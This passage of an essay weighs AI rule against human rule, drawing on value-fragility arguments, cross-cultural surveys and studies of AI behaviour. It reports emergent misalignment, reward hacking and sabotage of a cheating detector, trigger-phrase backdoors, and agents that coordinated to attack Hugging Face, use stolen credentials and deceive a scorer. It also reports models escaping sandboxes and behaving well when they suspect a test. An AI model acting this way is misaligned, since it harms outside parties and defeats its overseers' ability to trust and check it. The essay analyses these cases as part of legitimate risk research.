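It also matters what sort of difference there is between the ruler's values and yours.

| What the ruler wants | His division (*p*, *k*) | Your result if your values are √*p* + √*k* | Your result if your values are √(*p* × *k*) |
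|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure | 100, 0 | 71% | 0% |
| *p* + 0.9*k* | 100, 0 | 71% | 0% |
| √*p* + 0.5√*k* | 80, 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 60 units of pleasure, with the rest left for knowledge | 60, 40 | 99% | 98% |

The ruler in the second row seems to disagree with you only slightly, since he thinks a unit of knowledge is worth nine-tenths of a unit of pleasure. But he never gets tired of pleasure, so he always chooses another unit of it over any knowledge. The ruler in the third row gives knowledge a much lower weight but does you little harm, because he too wants some of each. The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and a ruler who wants a mixture is much safer than one who wants as much as possible of a single thing.

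Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of the future may be more like the product of several factors than their sum. A world of happy, free people who were all identical might fall far short of the best, and so might a varied population of contented drones. In their toy model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several independent factors, and its value is the product of those scores. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

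Whether real values multiply like this is a matter of moral judgement. It seems plausible for consciousness, since a universe in which nobody feels anything may well be worth nothing, but much less plausible for knowledge and novelty. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of people living in machines that feed them pleasant illusions, but he would still give up a lot to get that world instead of a world of paperclips.

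### Other people as paperclip-makers

The argument for fragility applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, and Carlsmith points out that this includes two people's values. If a small difference is enough to ruin the future, then most humans are as dangerous to each other as a misaligned AI is to humanity.

He finds that the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting AI values to go wrong apply to humans as well. Soares predicts that the first AI minds will be a tangle of mechanisms with no clear goal, and that what they end up wanting will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Human minds are also a tangle of mechanisms. Yudkowsky says that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects a goal. If there are no moral facts for reflection to discover, a view philosophers call anti-realism, then nothing similar corrects a person's goals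 either.

Real people already disagree about what a good future would be. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant illusions, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most charities, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's universe as wasted. Selfish people differ in a simpler way, since each wants good things for themselves.

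Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines near San Francisco. In the city and just across the bay, the lines all share a track, so it doesn't matter which one you take. Further out, one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Followed to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves a year later, since a book or a love affair might have changed their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to drop or weaken one of the assumptions, and that change may also make AI look less frightening.

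If tiny differences destroy all value, a human ruler would destroy it as surely as an AI would, so rule by AI would be no worse. If only large differences do, most humans are probably acceptable rulers by this standard, but an AI that had picked up most human values from its training might be acceptable too. People who hold premise 4 would then have to show that an AI's values would be much further from ours than other people's are, and the fragility argument can't show that.

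### Ways out

People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and superintelligent advisers could settle those. Carlsmith calls the hope of general agreement a convenient hypothesis about human psychology that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason for the agreement we see.

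Forethought also reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of ending well, because the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and want to bring it about. Forethought doubts this, because people who start from different views and reflect in different ways could reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake, and a dictator might have no interest in acting on those conclusions.

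Another hope is that a ruler's wants would be limited. The ruler in the last row of the table is nearly harmless because he is satisfied with 60 units of pleasure. Many selfish human wants seem limited in this way, since nobody can live in a thousand palaces at once. But a satisfied ruler must also care enough about others to leave the rest to them. Carlsmith adds that if limited wants would make a human safe, developers could try to build an AI with limited wants too.

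(Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a related idea, that the value of the future itself has an upper limit, which would make a nearly ideal future easier to reach. They conclude that most views of this kind are still demanding. On some of them, for example, good and bad things count separately and only so much good can count, so once the limit is near, extra good can't make up for even a little suffering.)

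A third response is to doubt that value is fragile. Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve a very particular kind of small difference, the loss of one whole part. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from people might get many details slightly wrong without losing any part completely, as the ruler in the third row of the table does. This is a good objection to the claim that any small error is fatal, but it doesn't settle how large the errors would be in situations that no training example covered.

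Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the world a nice place to live. He doesn't quantify this. He also warns against dwelling on what each of us would do with unlimited power, since people have never had to share all their values to live together, and have relied partly on preventing anyone from getting such power. His judgement seems right for the indifferent AI he considers, but an AI that cares about people in a distorted way is a harder case.

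### Descendants and neighbours

Robin Hanson argues that people who fear the values of future AI should, to be consistent, also fear those of future humans. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in another essay, human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, accident and economic change rather than because people reasoned their way to better ones. This would continue even without AI, so people ten generations from now might have values we would find alien. Hanson also expects AI systems to be fairly like us, because developers will build them to fill roles that humans designed for humans.

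Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that an AI that fits into the economy will have human-like values. He takes the point about future humans more seriously, but he doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by us as Hanson supposes. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree and be glad that later generations didn't keep his opinion. If the Greeks would still be horrified after understanding everything, it is odd to take comfort from their example. We are glad they didn't shape us to be more Greek, but almost any beings, even ones who loved suffering, would be glad of whatever process gave them their values.

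If Hanson is right about the drift, ordinary human history might also lose what we now value, though more slowly. That doesn't make AI rule any safer, and Carlsmith notes that the worry is about how good the future will be, not about anyone killing us. But the drift does weaken premise 4 in one way. Even if a human ruler's heirs governed for a thousand years, there would be no guarantee that anything like today's values survived unless he locked them in, and then he would lock in his mistakes too.

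Forethought shares some of Hanson's doubts about the causes of moral change. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them grew rich and won wars. If so, we have no reason to expect them to keep spreading once human labour has no economic value. Many groups also won better treatment by organising and protesting, but chickens can't do that, and neither could a digital mind designed never to complain.

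Matthew Barnett raised a different problem in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He agrees that he would probably fare badly if every powerful being were completely indifferent to him. But some people seem to believe the stronger claim that each new being with different values makes things worse for those already here. If so, ordinary population growth would harm us, because every baby grows up with its own aims and reduces everyone else's share of power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He equally doubts that he would be worse off among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AI systems. He adds that the outcome could be very bad if those systems were warlike, stood outside human culture or naturally banded together against people.

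Another commenter answered that newcomers do little harm because most people care about each other at least somewhat, and that a tenfold increase in population would be a catastrophe if all the newcomers would lie and steal whenever it benefited them. Barnett replied that even selfish people have reason to obey the law, since they might get caught. That may be true of neighbours, but nobody can enforce the law against a ruler who has already taken over.

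### What people in different societies agree on

How much people agree is partly an empirical question. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world for moral judgements of these behaviours and found 962, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for openly taking someone else's property, because it showed his dominance.

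The agreement is impressive, but the researchers looked only for these seven behaviours, so they couldn't find moral rules that differ from place to place and have nothing to do with cooperation. They relied on what visiting anthropologists chose to write down, and the records didn't mention all seven in every society. They also counted whether people approved of each behaviour, which doesn't show what people do when fairness conflicts with loyalty, or whom they count as part of the group they must help. Himmler, for example, praised loyalty, courage and respect for property in a speech about mass murder.

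Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi's *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001) compared how people rated different values as guiding principles in their lives, using broad samples from 13 nations and checking the result with schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Nearly everywhere, people put kindness to those close to them at or near the top, along with independence and concern for everyone's welfare. Power over others came near the bottom. In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Schwartz examined answers from tens of thousands of people in more than 60 countries and found that priorities differed far more among individuals within a country than between countries. So coming from the same country as a ruler is weak evidence that you share his priorities.

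People disagree more on particular issues. Forethought cites the World Values Survey as evidence that countries generally shift towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. But in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers to the same survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries had moved away from the rest.

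All of this evidence concerns the values people profess. The surveys are anonymous, which helps, but people can tick "helpful" on a form without giving anything up. The surveys also describe ordinary people, most of whom say they don't care much about power, and those who seize a country are probably not typical of them.

### From everyday norms to absolute power

Even sincere agreement about everyday life may not predict what people would do with unlimited resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of three theories of what makes a life go well: pleasant experience, getting what you want, or having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today people who hold any of these theories would pursue much the same things, because health, education and money help with all three. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories. It might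 make beings that feel constant bliss and know nothing, which would be close to ideal on the first theory and a terrible waste on the third.

Some of people's agreement about values today may also come from pressure to conform. Forethought mentions the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a divine revelation. A person with absolute power would face no such pressure, though the change among Mormons seems eventually to have become sincere, since most of them now disapprove of polygamy.

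Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, takes this further. In two December 2018 posts listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*, he compares human values to a machine-learning system, which can go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, as the CoinRun agent did, or on examples designed to fool it. Dai sees no reason why people's moral judgement should be different. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly might still give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them pleasures they couldn't resist or, while trying to help, produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. If so, a person's decency in ordinary life might not predict how they would behave with vast power.

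One of his examples is a computer game in which a species of apparently conscious creatures has accidentally evolved. Most people agree that killing is wrong, but they can still disagree about whether the player may switch the game off, whether it helps to save it first if nobody ever plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in another copy.

An AI safety researcher who discussed the posts with Dai thought the comparison was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in unfamiliar situations. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct check each other, but thought both can fail at once. He gave Nazism and cults as possible cases where other people had exploited such failures. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, because a gut feeling against killing can stop somebody whose grand theory of society requires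 it. This resembles Bennett's advice to test principles against sympathies. Such a check would help most when the victims are in front of the ruler and recognisably human, and less when the ruler is deciding whether to delete a saved game.

History gives Dai some support, since powerful and isolated rulers have often shown terrible judgement. But it can't test his larger claim, because no ruler has ever been in a situation as strange as the ones he describes. His argument is a reason to be unsure how any human would behave with such power, which is weaker than a reason to expect the worst.

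Dai also thought AI could help people reflect more carefully, or could take over some of the power humans hold now if someone designed it from the start to be safer than humans. That would reverse premise 4. But humans in an unfamiliar situation, advised by persuasive AIs, would have to decide which AI was safe enough to trust with that power.

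## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about their values

Anyone deciding which AI to trust with power would have to rely mostly on how it behaved before it had power. Researchers can now examine many examples of AI behaviour, from games played for points to a real break-in at a technology company. This evidence bears on premise 2, that advanced AI systems may lack human values, though the premise is about systems more capable than today's.

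An AI system may behave badly for different reasons, which have different implications for the argument. It may have goals that no human would have, such as filling the world with paperclips, which would support premise 2 directly. It may have learned ordinary human vices, such as spite or a love of domination, from its training text. In that case it would be a bad ruler of a familiar kind, much like the tyrants of human history. Or it may be over-zealous, pursuing a task with little regard for the harm it does to people. A powerful system with this fault could treat people as obstacles even without malice, as premise 3 predicts.

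### Generosity with nothing to lose

Economists measure generosity with simple games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the public goods game, each member of a group puts some points into a shared pot, which grows before the group divides it equally. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own points.

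*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models with human players. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game, and every model except DeepSeek would accept a lower offer than people would in the ultimatum game. When players could contribute to a shared pot, DeepSeek put in more than people did and Qwen put in less. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested older models on a trust game, in which one player sends points to another, who can send some back. The models returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for people.

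Models often look more generous than people, but their generosity doesn't work in the same way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared up to twelve models with the results of earlier human experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models began by giving about as much as people do. People usually give less in later rounds, but seven of the eleven models ended up giving more than they had at the start, three gave the same, and only one gave less. When a simple program matched its giving to what others gave, its contributions fell from 48% of its points to 7%, much as people's do.

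A model that keeps giving no matter how the others behave may be very generous, or it may not be taking their behaviour into account. Either way, these results don't suggest that models have copied human values in detail or that all AI systems share a single character. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies between companies and between generations of models, so a cooperative model may be followed by a less cooperative one. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), models played six games about cooperation and punishment, and those that reasoned step by step before answering cooperated less, which is a bad sign if more capable systems reason more.

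Tests with moral dilemmas give similar results. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 people, a representative US sample. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where following a rule conflicted with producing the best result, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing. In a second study, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, a flaw few people would want in a ruler making decisions about life and death.

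The biggest weakness in all these comparisons is that the models have nothing at stake. In the discussion of Davidson's note, one participant guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Westerner, but added that a model can't earn or lose money and would have no use for it. Another pointed out that people also sound nicer than they act, and expected AI agents with human-like incentives to behave much as people do. The same participant compared models to chain restaurants, which often give better service than small ones because they have more reputation to lose. That would be a reason to expect good service from models, but service given to protect a reputation wouldn't be kindness.

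These games also appear in many textbooks, so a model may just be giving the answer that a decent person would give. The results are therefore good evidence of the values expressed in a model's answers, but much weaker evidence of the values that guide its behaviour. They still count against the idea that models have learned nothing of human decency, since a model that had learned none of it would be unlikely to reproduce it so readily.

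### Insecure code and a taste for tyranny

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed how easily this decency can disappear. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The model's answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans and a proposal to invite leading Nazis to dinner. When the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one of its answers was to slaughter everybody who refused to accept it as leader.

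Control experiments help to explain this. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming somebody who trusted it, not just on the code being flawed. The model seems to have learned to be the sort of character who would do that.

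Researchers at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found more evidence for this explanation. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. They could make the model's answers more or less malicious by strengthening or weakening this pattern. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour.

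These are human vices that the model learned from text. Its answers resemble those of a film villain, and rulers throughout history have wanted to kill people who rejected their leadership. The harmful answers were only words, and most of the model's answers to the same questions were harmless. But the experiment undermines the hope that an AI would simply pick up kindness from human writing, since a small amount of training can also bring out the cruelty it learned there.

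### From cheating to sabotage

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether something similar could happen by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might make the program stop early in a way that the automatic test counts as a pass.

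The researchers taught a model about some of these tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used before, choosing tasks where they knew the tricks would work. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals while hiding them. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

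Ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good behaviour in conversations, fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned in many tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on the training tasks worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic compared the original result to Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*, who hears people call him base because his parents weren't married and decides to act accordingly.

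The cheating looks like too much zeal, because the training rewarded high scores and the model found a way to get them. The sabotage looks more like the result of a human association the model had learned, that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too. If the model had been pursuing points in a purely alien way, calling the tricks cheating should not have changed its behaviour. The experiment was artificial, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks that allowed them. But developers do train models on very large numbers of automatically scored tasks, and they can't be sure they have closed every loophole.

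### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, usually using a computer.) Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, but a mistake had made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

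OpenAI let three outside investigators examine more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and conduct of AI systems.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to the test. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

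METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

One reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the investigators, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. Over-zeal does explain much of what happened. But an agent trying to do what OpenAI wanted would have reported that its task was impossible. These agents tried to make it look as though they had done it, so they seem to have been pursuing the score rather than the task it was supposed to measure. By the usual definition that makes them misaligned,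 since nobody at OpenAI wanted high marks for work that hadn't been done. This goal is less strange than making paperclips, and any teacher will have seen it in students.

The agents usually recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided interfering with Hugging Face's running machines but carried on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others for permission to email a real researcher from an account that didn't belong to it, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulation. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One called its task impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

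The agents' loyalty was also recognisably human. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and rarely tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so a few agents looked for volunteers with little time left. One recruit wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, but then appears to have decided that fairness required the sacrifice. Cotra says that the agents put pressure on one another "in a very human way".

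Kindness within a group can make the group more dangerous to everybody else. The agents' concern for their peers evidently didn't extend to Hugging Face, or to the people at OpenAI who wanted an honest test. Earlier arguments for optimism relied on AI systems with different goals holding each other in check, but over 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for some hours quickly joined the attack. They were copies of a few similar models with similar tasks, so this is not strong evidence about AI systems from rival companies, but it is a reason not to rely on copies to check each other.

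To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she thinks could eventually lead to a takeover. This is one investigator's judgement, and a reader asked her how the agents would win. The agents she studied put great effort into deceiving an automatic scorer, and about 7% of the records contained faked actions, mostly small and obvious tests. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

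The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They didn't study how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We would most need those facts to say what the agents valued. The report does show that many capable agents had human-sounding scruples and mostly ignored them when they got in the way of a score.

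### The developers' own verdict

Anthropic also disclosed, in July and September 2026, that Claude models had been involved in security incidents during tests of their hacking skills. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic accused the company of telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and not a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter. A badly configured test can explain how a model reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what the model did there.

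In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round limits on its own tools, reached data that required a fee or a pass, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says these cases did very little damage. Claude seems to have been over-zealous, treating access restrictions as just another part of the task.

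Because of the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning by separating misalignment that would affect a model's conduct everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic considers a severe, undetected case of the first kind very unlikely and expects little harm from the second. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

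Anthropic is judging its own product here, and a great deal of its money depends on the answer. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he tentatively accepts the same rating for the next model, released in November 2026. But he worries that Anthropic assesses each model by how it differs from the previous one, because small changes could add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

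That model did much better than its predecessors on one test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by going outside it. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

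| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If these figures reflect what the models would do in real use, over-zeal is a fault that developers can largely train away, and it is weak evidence of what AI systems must be like. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could be real, or the models could have become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

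Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the matter as settled. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to raise its standards for alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was a precaution and not a response to any incident.

### King Lear's daughters

Shakespeare's King Lear decides to give up his throne and divide the kingdom among his daughters. He asks each how much she loves him. Goneril and Regan flatter him extravagantly and get the land. Once they have it, they strip him of his followers and leave him out in a storm. Cordelia, who does love him, refuses to flatter him and gets nothing.

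Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the risks of AI, uses the play to describe a problem with testing AI systems. People need to know how an AI would behave if it were in control, but they can only observe how it behaves while they are in control. As with a takeover in training, they cannot safely give the AI control to find out.

Lear's test also rewarded the false love it failed to detect, and it punished the one honest daughter. Developers who reward models for answers that people like run some risk of doing the same. An AI's good conduct could also end without the AI having lied, as Goneril did. It might sincerely intend to behave well and then behave differently in a situation unlike any it had met. As with Mugabe, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether the earlier good conduct was sincere.

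Some experiments already show models behaving well in one setting and badly in another. MacDiarmid's model behaved well in conversation but sabotaged code when it worked alone. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers only when that phrase was present, so anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have thought it harmless.

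The Hugging Face attack is useful evidence for the same reason. The man who found the wallet showed his operative values because he thought the street was empty. The agents rarely wrote about whether people would notice their actions, and at least one assumed that nobody was recording its reasoning. So their conduct is probably closer to what they would do unobserved than anything in the economic games. It was bad, but some of them held back from causing damage they could have caused, so it fell well short of what a malicious or wholly indifferent system might have done with the same access. Yet they had only a few days of freedom and no power over anybody, so Karnofsky's problem remains.

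### Is the good character a mask?

People who distrust the polite behaviour of language models sometimes draw them as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holding up a small smiling mask. The mask represents the helpful assistant, and the monster represents the underlying network, which learned to continue any text, including the words of murderers and saints.

Yudkowsky gave a reason for thinking this way in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). To predict what many different people will write, a system has to work out what each of them is thinking, which is a harder task than being any one of them. A system that can do this needn't resemble the people it predicts, just as an actress can play a drunk convincingly while sober and concentrating hard. On this view, the assistant's kindness belongs to the character the system is playing and is little evidence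 of the system's own values.

The opposing view is that there is no performer. An actress has a life outside the theatre, but nobody has shown that a language model has wishes of its own behind the character it plays. If it has none, the only values present are the character's, so it is sensible to make the character a good one. Anthropic is more or less trying to do this. *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, says that the team works on the "ideal persona" for Claude. Some Anthropic researchers have proposed a "persona selection model", which is close to Forethought's account of how training gives a model its persona.

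Betley's results fit this second view fairly well. When the assistant's good character broke down, it behaved like a stock villain rather than something incomprehensible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sounded like an overexcited team with a deadline. Someone who believes in the monster can reply that these are just more masks. That may be so, but then it is hard to say what observation would count as evidence against the monster.

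The experiments also give Claude's admirers little reason for confidence. If 6,000 examples of bad code can replace one character with another, a model's good character is shallow in a way that a decent adult's is not. Neither view settles whether that character would survive very long training on results, and Byrnes doubts that it would. The July agents' conduct is some evidence that habits of pursuing a score can already override a character's scruples. It therefore matters less whether anything is hidden behind the character than what determines which character appears, and whether the same one would appear if the AI held power.

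### Candidates for office

Voters have a similar problem with politicians, who are on their best behaviour before an election and may change after it. One commenter on Davidson's note asked Claude 3.6 whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as a temporary guardian of the world. Claude replied that it would be extremely hesitant to take power, would want checks on itself, would worry that power might corrupt its values and would try to make itself unnecessary. The answer is admirable, but a clever candidate would say the same, and Mugabe's promises of reconciliation also sounded good before he broke them.

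In some ways an AI is easier to vet than a politician, since developers can test it far more thoroughly and retrain it if they dislike what they find. But voters can usually look at decades of a candidate's behaviour, often from before the candidate thought of running, while a new model has only its training and its tests. Voters also know a lot about how people respond to power, because many thousands have held it. There are no former AI office-holders to learn from, and a rather different model may replace the current one every few months.

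Choosing the wrong model would also matter more than choosing the wrong politician, because a model with a hidden fault would have that fault in every office it filled, whereas a crooked politician's colleagues may be honest. The commenter who liked the idea of President Claude wanted it to serve a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement.

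## Whether values or outside constraints have restrained rulers

A fixed term limits a ruler's power whatever the ruler is like, so voters want one even for presidents they admire. Many political thinkers have believed that limits of this kind protect people much more than their rulers' good values do. If they are right, premise 4, that human rulers at least share our values, gives little reason to prefer human rule. The more important questions would be which limits could restrain an AI ruler, and whether they could still restrain a human ruler who had AI.

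### Planning for knaves

In an essay on the British Parliament from the early 1740s, David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He knew that most people aren't knaves, and he admitted that it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. A man usually avoids doing wrong partly because others would think less of him, but if the wrong helps his party, his party will approve. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a similar weakness, since one carried on because its peers were doing it.)

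In *Federalist* 51 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt their new constitution, James Madison explained how to restrain dishonest rulers. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they aren't, he wanted each branch of government to have the means and a selfish motive to resist the others. A president can veto a bill and a legislature can refuse to provide money, and ambitious people in both will use these powers to protect their own positions.

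Karl Popper thought that political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule, a question they answered with "the wise" or "the people". In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Asking whether an AI or a human would make a better ruler is another way of asking who should rule, so Popper's objection applies to it too.

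But a constitution restrains a ruler only if people enforce it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed free speech and secret ballots, and over the next two years Stalin's police shot more than 600,000 people. A supreme court has no army, so its rulings restrain a president only if officials and soldiers think they ought to obey them. Madison himself wrote in *Federalist* 55 that republican government requires more virtue in people than any other kind of government does. So the limits on a ruler may still depend on values, though mainly the values of people other than the ruler.

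### Why it helps when a ruler needs many supporters

Selectorate theory tries to explain how rulers behave without assuming anything about how kind they are. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow presented it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every ruler wants to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy the coalition may be about half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

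A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and government jobs, or with public goods, such as peace and clean water, which benefit everybody. Suppose a ruler of 20 million people has $500 million to spend. He can build a water system worth $100 to each citizen, or he can divide the money among the people who keep him in power. If he depends on 1,000 officers and officials, each would get $500,000, so they would much rather have the cash. If he depends on 10 million voters, each would get only $50, so they would rather have the water.

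In general, if a public good costs *C* and is worth *b* to each person, a coalition of *W* people prefers it when

*b* > *C* / *W*

In this example, the ruler builds the water system only if he needs more than five million supporters. The system would be worth $2 billion to the country, four times its cost, but a dictator who built it could lose his job to a rival who promised the officers the money.

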